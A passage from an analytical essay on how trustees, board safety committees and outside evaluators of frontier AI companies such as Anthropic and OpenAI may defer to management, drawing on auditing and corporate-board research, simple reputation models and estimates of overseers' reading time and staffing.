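Shared values can have a similar effect on people with no previous relationship. In *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, Bauer gave experienced auditors an ambiguous accounting question and varied how strongly they identified with the client. The published version, *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, reports that auditors who shared the client's values agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment, although they had no history with the client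 and so no past fees to protect. The effect disappeared when Bauer made their identity as auditors more prominent. The results were inconclusive for a question with a clear answer. Shared values may therefore matter mainly when the evidence leaves room for judgement, as it usually does with a new AI model.

### How a sincere safety motive can favour approval

Many people who agree to oversee an AI company do so because they share its stated purpose. Anthropic's prospectus, as Reuters quotes it, describes a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". An overseer who accepts that can reason her way to approving a risky launch for the sake of safety:

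1. Other companies will soon build equally powerful AI, whatever this one does.
2. The world is safer if this company is at the frontier than if only its rivals are.
3. Delaying this model would seriously damage the company's position.
4. Losing that position would add more danger than the delay would remove.

If all four premises are true, she should approve the launch, and doing so is not a sign of capture. But each premise can seem obvious to everyone in the room and still be false.

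The claim that rivals will build it anyway is the best supported, because several companies are close to the frontier. But rivals partly respond to one another, so a delay by a leading company may give the others less reason to hurry.

The claim that this company is safer than its rivals deserves more suspicion. If the overseers of four companies each believe that theirs is the safest, at least three groups are wrong. Some overseers do doubt that their own company is the safest. In 2023, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. A company's safety advantage also depends largely on its willingness to hold back a dangerous model. Overseers who approve every launch to keep the company ahead therefore give up the advantage that made its lead worth protecting.

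Whether a delay would damage the company depends on how long it lasts and what the company gives up. According to Reuters, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos Preview model, and its prospectus says it chose not to develop image and video generators, though they were commercially attractive. The company still reached a valuation of about $2 trillion. A company can evidently show some restraint without serious damage, at least if it is doing well and its main products lie elsewhere.

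The overseer must still weigh the danger of launching against the danger of delaying, and nobody has the numbers this requires. Suppose a three-month delay would cut the chance of a disaster caused by the model from 2% to 1%. Suppose it would also create a 10% chance that the company loses its lead, which would raise the overall chance of disaster by 5 percentage points. The delay then removes 1 point of risk and adds half a point (10% of 5), so the overseer should insist on it. But if she believes that losing the lead would add more than 10 points, she should approve the launch. At 20 points, for example, the delay would add 2 points of risk.

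Safety tests can give an overseer a rough idea of how dangerous the company's model is, but they can't measure how much worse the world would be if a rival were ahead. She will probably base her estimate of that on conversations, many of them with executives who started or joined the company because they thought the world would be much worse.

This reasoning also makes independence from commercial success harder to distinguish from independence from management. A trustee who believes that Anthropic's revenue pays for the safest research at the frontier has a reason to want that revenue, even if she is banned from owning shares.

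### When commitment to the mission leads to resistance

Commitment to the mission can also turn an overseer against management. At OpenAI in 2023, Toner told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Someone who only wanted to avoid conflict or stay friendly with executives would not have said that. Choosing overseers who care little about safety would be a poor remedy for deference, because they might lack the energy to read the test results or the nerve to delay a launch.

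Observers often cite the US Environmental Protection Agency as an agency that industry has not captured. Kwak points out that people who want to work there tend to have strong views about protecting the environment and expect the job to involve standing up to polluters. Kwak also notes that other scholars attribute the agency's conduct to career ambitions and professional standards. The staff's shared purpose helps the agency because most of the companies they regulate don't claim to exist for the sake of clean air. AI companies, however, say they exist to benefit humanity, so someone who joins an oversight body out of concern for humanity may feel that she is on the company's side.

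An overseer's deference seems to depend on whether she is attached to the mission or to the company. Herda and Lavelle, in *Client identification and client commitment in a privately held client setting*, found that identifying with a client and being committed to it had opposite effects on auditors' objectivity. Since Bamber and Iyer found that identification makes auditors more compliant, commitment appears to make them less so. If that holds for AI companies, an overseer can care a great deal about what happens to a company and still judge it well, as long as she doesn't come to see its standing as her own.

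Inspiring executives may make it harder for overseers to stay objective. A survey of 198 auditors in Sweden found that they were less objective when they saw a client's managers as "transformational" leaders, who win people over with a vision (Neidermeyer, 2017). Identification with the client explained only part of the effect. The clients were paying these auditors, but such a vision could plausibly also sway overseers who receive nothing.

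An overseer can check her judgment by imagining that a rival company had submitted the same model with the same test results. If she would have delayed the rival's model, she needs a specific reason for treating this one differently, such as better safeguards or staff with a record of reporting problems, rather than a general belief that her own company is more careful.

### Mixed membership, rotation and an assigned dissenter

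Kwak suggests drawing regulators from a wider range of backgrounds, so that fewer of them share an industry's assumptions. Anthropic's Trust already has an economist, an astrophysicist and a foreign-policy specialist. But people from different professions can all believe that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, so an oversight body needs at least one member who seriously doubts it. However, executives may confide less in a body that includes a sceptic, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, and Kwak accepts that closeness helps information flow.

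Overseers may be less likely to defer to management if they know one another well. *Board Social Capital and CEO Pay*, from the University of South Carolina, describes research on large American companies in which chief executives' pay matched shareholders' returns more closely when the independent directors had longer and stronger ties with one another. These directors had money at stake, and the finding is only a correlation. Still, a trustee who has had dinner with the other trustees may find it easier to call one of them and say that the company's explanation made no sense.

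Rotation breaks up friendships with executives but does much less about a shared mission. Bauer's auditors tended to favour clients they had only just encountered, and a new trustee can arrive with the same beliefs as the old one. New overseers may also be easier to persuade. *Clients' Expectations on Audit Judgments* surveyed 124 accountants in senior finance or executive jobs at companies, and those whose auditors were fairly new were somewhat more likely to think they could win a disagreement with them. Together with Bamber and Iyer's finding that experience makes auditors firmer, this counts against very short terms.

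An assigned dissenter looks more promising. Before each important decision, one member would be assigned to argue against management's proposal, with the full test results and time to prepare. Kwak recommends devil's advocates inside agencies and cites an experiment in which people on either side of a legal dispute lost their bias towards their own side after listing the weaknesses in their own case. The role also protects friendships, because an executive has little reason to take offence when a colleague does the job she was given. Moore and colleagues' results suggest that the dissenter would come to believe some of her own arguments, which would be useful among people who share a mission.

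Dissent can become a ritual that everyone sits through before approving the launch. In Kwak's own example, the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him strongly, and the Fed's policy did not change. A dissenter would have more effect if the committee had to answer her objections in writing, and more still if her objection alone could force another test.

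Bauer's experiment suggests that reminding overseers of their role before they decide could be an easier remedy. But auditors belong to a profession, with exams, written standards and colleagues outside the client who would disapprove of a lapse, and trustees of AI companies have nothing like that yet. Reading the Trust's duties aloud before a vote would take a minute, but it would be a weak substitute for belonging to a profession.

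## When does an overseer's reputation favour approval?

An overseer who has no friends at the company and doubts its mission still cares what other people think of her. Concern for her reputation can make her stricter or more lenient, depending on who is watching and what they can see.

Ben Bernanke joined Anthropic's Trust in July 2026. *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust* (Stan, 2026) called him a heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. His name gave the company some credibility, and he took on some risk, because a disgrace at Anthropic would now also damage his reputation. That gives him a good reason to ask hard questions before a release. When Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee, he tried to limit how much credibility his name gave the company. He wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

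Once an overseer has approved a model, the same concern for her reputation gives her a reason to keep quiet about any danger she finds later, because announcing it would reveal that she had missed it.

### Blame for delays and blame for disasters

When an overseer blocks a release, everyone at the company knows that day who did it and can see what they lost as a result, but nobody can see an accident that the delay prevented. If she approves a harmful model instead, the harm may come months later, through a stranger's misuse. People will then blame the stranger or the company, and few will remember that a committee approved the release.

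Imagine that a model has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm to society. A delay would do 2 units of harm but would give staff time to find and fix the fault. Delaying is right because it avoids an expected 5 units of harm.

If the overseer thinks only of her reputation, she approves. Delaying is certain to lose her 1 unit of reputation, while approving loses her 10 if harm follows and people trace it to her. With a 5% chance of harm and a one-in-five chance that people trace it to her, her expected loss from approving is 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.1, a tenth of her loss from delaying.

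Better tracing doesn't change her decision by itself. Even if people always connected the harm with her, approving would cost her only 0.5 on average. In general, she delays only if the chance of harm is above

d / (t × b),

where d is the blame for delaying, t is the chance that people trace the harm to her, and b is the blame if they do. With the numbers above, that threshold is 50%. Society gains from a delay whenever the chance of harm is above 2%.

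| Change | She delays if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| People always trace the harm to her | 10% |
| Blame for harm rises from 10 to 50 | 10% |
| Blame for delaying falls from 1 to 0.2 | 10% |
| Any two of these changes | 2% |
| All three | 0.4% |

Any two of the changes reverse her decision and, with these numbers, make her threshold equal to society's. All three together would make her too strict. She would delay a model with a 1% chance of harm, imposing a loss of 2 on society to avoid an expected loss of 1.

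A conscience can also reverse her decision. Delaying saves society 3 on balance, but she loses 0.9 more in reputation than if she approved. She will therefore delay if she minds a loss to society at least 30% as much as an equal loss to herself, as most people who accept such a job probably do. In a closer case, such as a 2.5% chance of harm, she would have to mind society's loss almost twice as much as her own.

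With the same numbers, she also has a reason to stay silent after approving a model. Suppose she learns a month later that it is doing harm. If she says so, she loses 10 for certain, but if she keeps quiet, she loses 10 only one time in five, or 2 on average. She gains nothing from silence if people are going to trace the harm to her anyway, so tracing does more to get her to speak up than to make her strict at the start.

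Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's committee, had not commented publicly on the company's recent safety incidents by September 2026, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. The illustration predicts this silence, but confidentiality or a lawyer's advice could explain it just as well.

An overseer also attracts less blame for a delay when the public is already alarmed. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI held back its newest model, and the former OpenAI director Helen Toner called this "a good decision on their part" in an interview carried by WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). But OpenAI announced this delay as its own decision, and an overseer who forced one on unwilling executives might be received less favourably.

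### How people spoke of the former OpenAI directors

The directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 were blamed at once. *TIME* wrote in May 2024 that the dismissal had seemed likely to wreck OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion, and that the company's plan to insulate AI development from the profit motive had appeared to "almost everyone" to backfire badly. *The New York Times* concluded that AI now belonged to the capitalists. These judgements all concern the damage done that week, but nobody could observe whatever harm the directors hoped to prevent by removing Altman.

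The longer-term effect on Toner looks much milder. By November 2026 she headed Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where she already worked in 2023. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) describes its staff of about 50, who brief American lawmakers and agencies. Asked whether she would vote the same way again, she answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful. She and her former colleague Tasha McCauley have since argued in *The Economist* that self-regulation by AI companies will be unenforceable without outside oversight.

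Toner's experience suggests that an overseer's career can survive a very unpopular decision, and perhaps even benefit from it, if she depends for work on people who value criticism of AI companies. A lawmaker may well prefer advice from someone who once stood up to a chief executive. The same decision would have been riskier for a technology executive who hoped to join other boards.

### When other boards reward strictness

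Levit and Malenko (2014, final version 2016) model this dependence on the audience mathematically in *The Labor Market for Directors and Externalities in Corporate Governance*. Directors in their model want invitations to other boards, and can earn them with a reputation for being either strict or friendly to management. Which reputation wins more invitations depends on who controls the other boards.

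The model has two identical companies. Each director first votes on whether to move control of her own company from its managers to its shareholders, for instance by separating the jobs of chief executive and chair. Outsiders see the result but not the individual votes. A director may then resign for unrelated reasons. Whoever controls that company picks the replacement, and shareholders want someone strict while managers want someone friendly.

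A director votes for shareholder control if

Δ > (α × δ / K) × (1 − 2τ).

Here Δ is how much she herself prefers shareholder control, α is what another board seat is worth to her, δ is the chance that the other company has a vacancy, K is the number of directors on each board, and τ is the chance that shareholders control the other company.

If τ is one half, the right-hand side is zero and she votes as she thinks best. In one of Levit and Malenko's examples, α is 50, δ is 0.2 and K is 9, so the first bracket is about 1.1. If shareholders have a 10% chance of controlling the other company, she sides with her managers unless she prefers shareholder control by more than about 0.9. If they have a 90% chance, she votes for shareholder control even when she thinks it somewhat worse for the company.

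Each such vote also makes strictness more attractive to other directors, because a company whose shareholders take control will look for strict directors. The same starting conditions can therefore lead to very different outcomes. In the example, when α is 5, there is only one stable outcome, in which shareholders win control about 35% of the time. When α is 50, shareholders may nearly always win or nearly always lose, depending on what directors expect of one another.

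Reputation can have this effect even on overseers with no financial stake. Levit and Malenko cite surveys in which directors rank prestige, connections, intellectual stimulation and power above their fees. The effect is also stronger in a small market, and only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. If those companies' executives choose the overseers, a trustee who hopes to serve at another AI company has a reason to seem easy to work with.

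Christiano's move from Anthropic's Trust to OpenAI's committee is weak evidence against this worry, since his public warnings did not prevent his appointment. But the attorneys general had required OpenAI to find an outsider, and a reputation for strictness may help a candidate more when someone outside the company insists on it.

The evidence on ordinary directors is mixed, as the model would suggest. Levit and Malenko cite Coles and Hoi, who found that directors who rejected Pennsylvania's legal protections against takeovers were three times as likely to gain more board seats as directors who kept them. But they also cite Marshall, who found that directors who resigned over a dispute lost seats over the next five years, and Helland, who found that directors of companies charged with fraud gained seats. Lel and Miller (2015) compared countries and found that a reputation for being shareholder-friendly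 helps directors win seats where investor protection is strong.

### What accounting failures cost directors

Overseers sometimes face substantial blame for approving something harmful. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied 409 American companies that corrected their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. At the 264 companies that had overstated their profits, 48% of outside directors left within three years, compared with 33% at similarly performing companies in the same industries that corrected nothing, and about 18% at companies that made purely technical corrections.

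The directors of the companies that had overstated profits also lost 25% of their seats on other boards. Audit committee members, who oversee the accounts, lost more of their seats than their colleagues did, and worse errors led to more lost seats. But shareholders sued only 78 of the 2,016 directors in the whole sample, and no director paid anything in the settlements with known terms.

So these directors were hurt by the damage to their reputations, but their departure rate was only about 15 percentage points higher than at similar companies, a much smaller effect than the headline 48% suggests. Srinivasan also couldn't rule out that many of them chose to leave. Accounting errors are unusually easy to trace, because the company itself publishes the correction and the audit committee has named members with a defined duty. If an AI model helps someone commit a crime, investigators may struggle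 to show that the model made any difference, let alone that a committee should have foreseen it.

### Leaving before the bad news

A director who expects a disgrace can also protect her reputation by leaving first. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015; final version 2017), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, looked for this among 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010. They predicted each director's chance of staying another year from factors such as her age, other jobs and the company's recent results. They counted a departure as a surprise if that chance was above 75%, as it was for about 30% of the 7,154 departures.

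They then checked whether the company suffered a bad event in the next 12 months: a correction of its accounts because of irregularities, a fraud lawsuit by shareholders, a badly received acquisition or a collapse in its share price. In an average year, 18.8% of companies had such an event. A surprise departure raised the chance by about 3 percentage points, while an expected departure made no difference.

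To test whether losing a good director might itself cause trouble, Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 124 directors who had died in office. A death removes a director just as suddenly but cannot be a response to bad news she saw coming. They found no rise in bad events after the deaths, which suggests that the other directors left because they expected trouble. With so few deaths, the test may have missed a modest effect, and some who left may have been avoiding extra work rather than shame. An early version of the paper was titled *The dark side of outside directors* (2010), with a subtitle about whether directors quit when they are most needed.

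Three percentage points is a weak signal, so an outsider who sees an overseer leave without explanation should worry only slightly more than before. Stated reasons may not help much either, since Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite a finding by Bar-Hava and others that directors generally do not give their true reasons for leaving.

Since 2023, no overseer of a leading AI company appears to have resigned and publicly cited a dispute with management as the reason, though the ordinary explanations given for departures from Anthropic's Trust may all be true. The people who have done so were employees. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Altman conceded that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, where his criticism of OpenAI presumably did not count against him. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from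 Anthropic to draw attention to what he considered irresponsible development.

Outsiders can learn much less from an unexplained exit. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* reported that Robinson, who led OpenAI's Safety Systems team, had left for unclear reasons. A month earlier he had written that he did not know "whether we are changing fast enough". He may have left in protest or for some other reason.

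### Published reasons, sealed votes and protected resignations

If an oversight committee published its reasons for every decision, people could trace a bad approval more easily, and a delay might attract less blame because critics could read the case for it. Together, these two changes from the table could be enough. But reasons can reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, so the committee might have to publish some of them months later. It should explain approvals as fully as delays, or members will learn that they can avoid attention by approving.

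Publishing each member's vote is riskier. Levit and Malenko extended their model to let outsiders see individual votes, and found that this strengthens the incentive to behave in whatever way the market already rewards. If executives at other AI companies choose the next overseers and prefer friendly ones, open voting will produce less dissent. American listed companies do not have to publish how directors vote, but since 2004 China has required companies to name independent directors who vote against the majority.

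A sealed record would avoid much of that problem. Each member would write down her vote and her reasons, and an outside body would open the record only after a serious incident. This would make harm easier to trace without exposing members to more blame for ordinary objections. Members might record objections just to cover themselves, so dissenters should also write down what test or safeguard would have changed their minds.

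An overseer who resigns needs the freedom to say why. Her contract should not stop her from discussing safety or criticising the company, and the company should not be able to sue her for an honest account that leaves out technical secrets. This freedom also helps her while she is in office, because executives who know she can leave and explain why have a reason to settle disputes with her.

Since 2004, American listed companies have had to disclose within four business days that a director left over a disagreement, whether or not she asked them to. Anthropic's directors are covered by that rule now that its shares trade publicly, but its trustees are not directors and presumably aren't covered. The company could voluntarily extend the rule to them. Requiring every departing trustee to sign her own statement, even if she had no complaint, would work better, because a trustee who wanted to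 hide that she left over a danger would then have to give a false reason in writing. She could send any details that were unsafe to publish to a state attorney general instead.

A drawback of making resignation easier is that the overseer most willing to object is also the one most likely to leave. If Christiano left OpenAI's committee in protest, the public would learn something important, but the committee would lose one of its two members from outside the company's board.

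## How much can part-time overseers without staff check?

An overseer needs evidence to object to a release, and most overseers don't have the time to collect it. Trustees and outside directors usually have other jobs, while the people they oversee work on the models full time. Even an overseer who is suspicious, brave and free of any tie to the company can approve what management proposes because she found nothing wrong in the time she had.

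### How a shortage of time becomes approval

Suppose a committee member receives an assessment concluding that a new model can't help an amateur make a biological weapon. To check this for herself, she would need computing power, specialists and several weeks. In one afternoon, though, she can check whether the company ran the tests its policy requires, whether the right people signed off, and whether the scores fell below the company's thresholds. So she checks the procedure. She can catch a skipped step this way, which is a real warning. But management wrote the procedure, and a dangerous model can pass every step if the steps are badly designed.

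Sometimes the written procedure doesn't cover what a committee member needs to check. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for models at its highest danger level, "critical", because the company planned to write them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI then classed its Astra model as critical in cyber capability without having updated the framework. The company had said in August that it would update the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Until the update, a committee member would have had no written standard to compare Astra's safeguards with. She would have had to judge them on their merits, which takes much more time and knowledge.

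If a launch goes ahead unless the committee objects, a member who runs out of time to finish reading has in effect approved it, whereas if the company needs the committee's consent, her unfinished reading holds up the launch. Under OpenAI's 2024 announcement, the committee could delay a release, which sounds like the first arrangement. The 2025 restructuring agreements refer to an approval right, which sounds like the second, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets it out. A right of consent also protects a busy member less than it seems to once the company has fixed a launch date, because she has to give reasons for refusing to sign but not for signing.

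Directors of ordinary companies have a similar problem. *Board Overload* (Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo, 2026) found that large American companies' boards met an average of 7.7 times in 2024, slightly less often than twenty years earlier, although regulators and investors had given them many more subjects to oversee. It cites a study in which directors of large companies received about 600 pages before a meeting and spent three to four hours reading them, or 18 to 24 seconds a page. In a related survey, 57% of directors had trouble finding the key messages in their board papers, and 42% said managers had not been open enough about bad news. These figures come from Board Intelligence, a firm that advises boards and so has a commercial reason to find them struggling.

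Shapira and colleagues argue that overloaded directors take mental shortcuts, question the chief executive less and rely too heavily on people they regard as experts. At an AI company, most of the available experts work for management.

### Time, staff and technical expertise

An overseer can be short of time, staff or technical expertise, and fixing one of these shortages may do little for the others. A professor of machine learning who gives a committee two days a month knows what to ask but doesn't have time to follow up on the answers. He needs fewer other duties, or papers that arrive three weeks before a launch instead of three days. A retired lawyer who gives the committee four days a week can read everything but may not notice that a test was too easy. She needs a colleague who understands testing, and an extra day a week would be no substitute. Even together, they would need staff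 to rerun an experiment or search thousands of records of a model's behaviour.

Staff also work between meetings. OpenAI's responders handled a warning on 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. A committee that met eight times a year at even intervals would have had less than a one-in-three chance of meeting in those two weeks. A full-time analyst with access to incident reports could have called the members together.

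Even with analysts, an oversight body needs members with time and knowledge. A member who knows nothing about AI can't tell whether her analysts are any good, so she may defer to them instead of to management. A member with no time won't read what they write.

The safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board seems short of both time and technical expertise. Its two members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither is a specialist in machine learning, and Narasimhan has a very large drug company to manage. Anthropic's safety staff may give them excellent help, but those staff report to the executives.

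### What OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust have to work with

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is shorter on time than on expertise. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano can both read a technical assessment critically, but all the committee's members are part-time, and several have had demanding jobs elsewhere. When OpenAI announced the committee's membership in 2024, Kolter ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon and Adam D'Angelo ran Quora. Christiano joined while he was a senior technical adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he would stay out of all model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI. That addresses a conflict of interest but leaves unclear how many hours he has for the committee.

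Under the restructuring agreements, the company must give the Foundation the personnel and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. The details are in a separate contract that OpenAI has not published. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that it had found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help the Foundation oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the ones it announced were for grant-making and general operations. It still had no chief executive.

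Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders don't think of the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor had been asked only whether the nonprofit employed AI safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's role. The committee could also be using company employees without OpenAI having said so. The Foundation's later statement about Christiano's appointment mentioned no supporting staff.

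Lack of money can't explain the shortage of staff. The Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion, and the Foundation had planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year. Ten analysts at an assumed $500,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or 0.5% of that $1 billion.

Even less is known about the resources of Anthropic's Trust. Anthropic has described its five trustees, their fields of expertise and their powers, but in its 2023 description it didn't give a staff count or budget. The "team" that Richard Fontaine met before joining could have been employees or just the other trustees. On this evidence, an outsider can't tell whether the trustees have several analysts or none.

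### A year of reading at Anthropic

A rough calculation shows how much a trustee working alone could check. Anthropic publishes a system card for each important model, describing what the model can do and what risks it poses. Mowshowitz mentions Fable and Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in his reading of the prospectus, and Anthropic also gave selected users Mythos Preview. That makes at least five models in 2026, and the number is probably higher.

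The rest of the calculation depends on assumptions. If a trustee works 15 hours a month for the Trust and spends half of that in meetings and calls, she has 90 hours a year for reading and checking. Suppose a system card is 200 pages long and 50 of its claims matter to the decision.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models in 2026 | At least 5 | Public releases, including limited ones |
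| Length of a system card | 200 pages | Assumption |
| Careful reading | 20 pages an hour | Assumption |
| Trustee's time for reading and checking | 90 hours a year | Assumption |
| Time to read five cards | 50 hours | Calculated |
| Time to trace one claim to the original test results | 4 hours | Assumption |
| Time to trace 50 claims for each of five models | 1,000 hours | Calculated |

She can read all five cards carefully and have 40 hours left. With ten models, the reading alone would take 100 hours, slightly more than she has. If she read as fast as the directors with 600-page packs, she would finish each card in 60 to 80 minutes but probably absorb very little. Tracing all the important claims for five models would take her more than eleven years, while a full-time analyst working 1,800 hours a year could do it in under seven months.

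Checking a random sample of claims can catch a great deal without tracing every one. Suppose three of the 50 claims in a card are seriously misleading. With her 40 spare hours, the trustee can check two claims per model, which gives her about a 12% chance of finding at least one of the three. An analyst who checked 20 claims per model would have a 79% chance, and would need only 400 hours a year for all five models. Executives would also have a good reason to get all 50 claims right if they knew that somebody would check 20 but didn't know which ones.

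These numbers overstate how much the trustee can check, because they leave out everything she receives besides system cards and spread her work evenly over the year. If a card arrives five days before a launch and she can spare two hours each evening, she will finish reading it on the last night, and waiting for answers to any questions she still has will delay the launch.

### What happens when directors are distracted

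*Distracted Directors* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and Lel, 2014) used directors' deaths to study the effect of a lack of time. Comparing busy directors with less busy ones can't show this effect, because able people get more invitations to join boards. When a director dies, the other members of her committees have to take over some of her work. If one of them also sits on a second company's board, he suddenly has less time for that company, although neither his ability nor the company has changed.

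The researchers found 633 deaths of independent directors between 1988 and 2007, which affected 2,551 companies connected through shared directors. After a sudden death, the connected company's shares fell by 1.55% on average if the shared director had served on a committee with the person who died. If they had served on the same board but different committees, the shares barely moved (0.19%, not statistically significant). This comparison helps separate the effect of extra work from the effect of losing a colleague, because only the directors who had shared a committee inherited its work.

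The fall in share prices reflects investors' fears, which could have been mistaken. But Falato and colleagues also found that the affected companies' accounts became less reliable and their chief executives extracted more for themselves, as one would expect if the boards were monitoring less. Share prices fell more when the directors involved were already busy.

Masulis and Zhang (2018), in *How Valuable are Independent Directors?*, looked at a wider range of distractions, including serious illness, a major award, and a takeover or crisis at another company where the director had an important role. Across about 1,500 American companies from 2000 to 2013, such events distracted 21.9% of independent directors in a typical year. Distracted directors were only 1.2 percentage points more likely to miss at least a quarter of their meetings. But when the share of distracted directors rose by one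 standard deviation, the company's return on assets fell by 2.9% relative to the median. Its accounts and acquisitions also got worse. Since attendance changed little, much of the damage probably came from directors who turned up less prepared.

Masulis and Zhang found that distraction did more harm when it affected directors who had joined before the chief executive took office. They found no significant effect when it affected outside directors with other ties to the company. This suggests an overseer's time is valuable mainly if she is independent enough to use it. Giving analysts to a committee captured by management might therefore achieve little. Independent members also need time, and without it much of their independence may go unused.

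Being busy elsewhere can sometimes help overseers. *Busy Directors* reports that directors who became busier on one board monitored a second company more when the work on one helped with the other, and less when it got in the way. Christiano's government work may help him in this way. The research also found that directors usually try harder when their colleagues do, except in a crisis, so one distracted member could lower the effort of everyone on a small committee.

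In Renjie and Verwijmeren's *Director Attention and Firm Value*, companies with distracted directors tended to become inactive, as if their managers were making less effort. These results therefore don't show that distracted overseers would let an AI company take more risks, but a manager racing several rivals to release a model would probably not become inactive. The directors in the study also commonly held shares, which evidently did not keep them attentive.

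### The "Board 3.0" proposal

Gilson and Gordon (2019) argue in *Board 3.0* that this weakness is built into the modern board. They call today's directors "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". Directors are thinly informed because management sets most of the agenda and assembles the papers, and under-resourced because they have nobody to prepare a critical analysis for them. Their motivation is limited because their pay hardly depends on how well they do the job, and many are retired or near the end of their careers.

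The bank JPMorgan Chase is their example of how companies have outgrown this arrangement. Between 1976 and 2017, partly through mergers, its revenue grew from $1.8 billion to $99.6 billion and its workforce from under 10,000 to over 250,000, while its board shrank from 24 directors to about a dozen. The bank lost $6.2 billion on trades meant to reduce its risks.

Gilson and Gordon observe that directors who know they are poorly informed tend to judge management by the share price, because it reflects the views of outside analysts who have at least studied the company. A safety committee has no comparable number for judging safety. A high share price might even reflect investors' hopes for the same model that worries the committee.

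One proposal would add a new type of director to the board, alongside the ordinary ones. These directors would be in mid-career and would sit on a committee that reviews the company's strategy. An analysis office inside the company would support them, and they could hire outside consultants when they needed more help. The model comes from private equity firms, which buy whole companies and may spend thousands of hours a year supervising each one. Term limits would reduce the risk that the new directors come to defer to management.

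An AI company could easily copy the office and the consultants, but motivating the overseers would be harder. Gilson and Gordon would pay the new directors mainly in long-term stock, which would give a safety overseer the financial stake that Anthropic and OpenAI's regulators have tried to keep out of safety decisions. Without the stock, a company would have to rely on an overseer's sense of duty, interest in the work and concern for her reputation. Gilson and Gordon also designed the office mainly to judge business strategy, so their case for it doesn't show that it would be good at finding dangerous models. They warn that it would be expensive and could cause friction with management, though for a safety committee some of that friction would be a sign that the office was working.

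### Staff, lawyers and a budget of their own

Giving overseers their own staff would improve checking more than the other possible remedies, for the reasons in the calculation above. Software could do some of the reading, and Shapira and colleagues mention AI tools as one way to cope with long board papers. But an overseer who used OpenAI's model to summarise the evidence about that same model would be relying on the product she was reviewing. She should at least use a different company's system and check a sample of its summaries by hand.

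An overseer's own lawyer would cost much less than a team of analysts, and would matter most in a dispute. The company's lawyers represent the company, including when trustees and executives disagree about whether the trustees may see a document. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether its nonprofit board has separate counsel. The company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the annual training for directors who sit on both the nonprofit and company boards. The training may be accurate, but a director unsure whether her duty to the nonprofit required her to overrule the company would want to ask someone else. However, a lawyer can't tell her whether a safety test was any good.

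If executives approve the budget for the committee's staff and lawyers each year, they can cut it after the committee delays a launch and call the cut an efficiency measure. They would find it harder to punish the committee this way if the budget were a fixed sum for several years or a small percentage of what the company spends on training models. The restructuring agreements already contain a similar protection for another overseer, California's attorney general, who can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

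Staff could also bring management's views into the committee. Many of the people who can judge an advanced model have worked for the company that built it or for one of its rivals, and a former employee may share her old colleagues' assumptions about which risks are serious. But she will also know which results the engineers privately distrust and where to look for tests left out of the report. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, but he still criticises the industry in public.

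Employees on loan from the company are a bigger worry than former employees. OpenAI could meet its duty to supply "personnel" by lending the committee its own staff, but they would expect to return to the managers whose work they had been checking. The committee should therefore hire its own analysts, including some from universities or government, and decide on their promotions. It could have a former employee and an outsider assess the same evidence separately before comparing notes. A member with only a few hours to spare could then focus on the points where the two disagreed.

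## Do outside evaluators face the same pressures?

Outside evaluators escape some of the pressures on trustees and committee members. They don't sit in board meetings with the executives, and most of them test AI models for a living, so they have more time and technical knowledge than a trustee with another job. But they can rarely study an unreleased model unless the company invites them. The company usually supplies the data and decides how long they have access, and it doesn't have to invite them back.

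An evaluator can depend on a company for access without receiving any money from it. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost". A company can drop an evaluator by not asking for another evaluation, whereas a trustee who annoys management keeps her seat until someone removes her.

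The science also leaves evaluators a lot of room for judgement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. One honest evaluator could therefore find a result reassuring while another finds it worrying, and the company would probably prefer to invite back the one who was reassured.

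### What METR conceded to four companies

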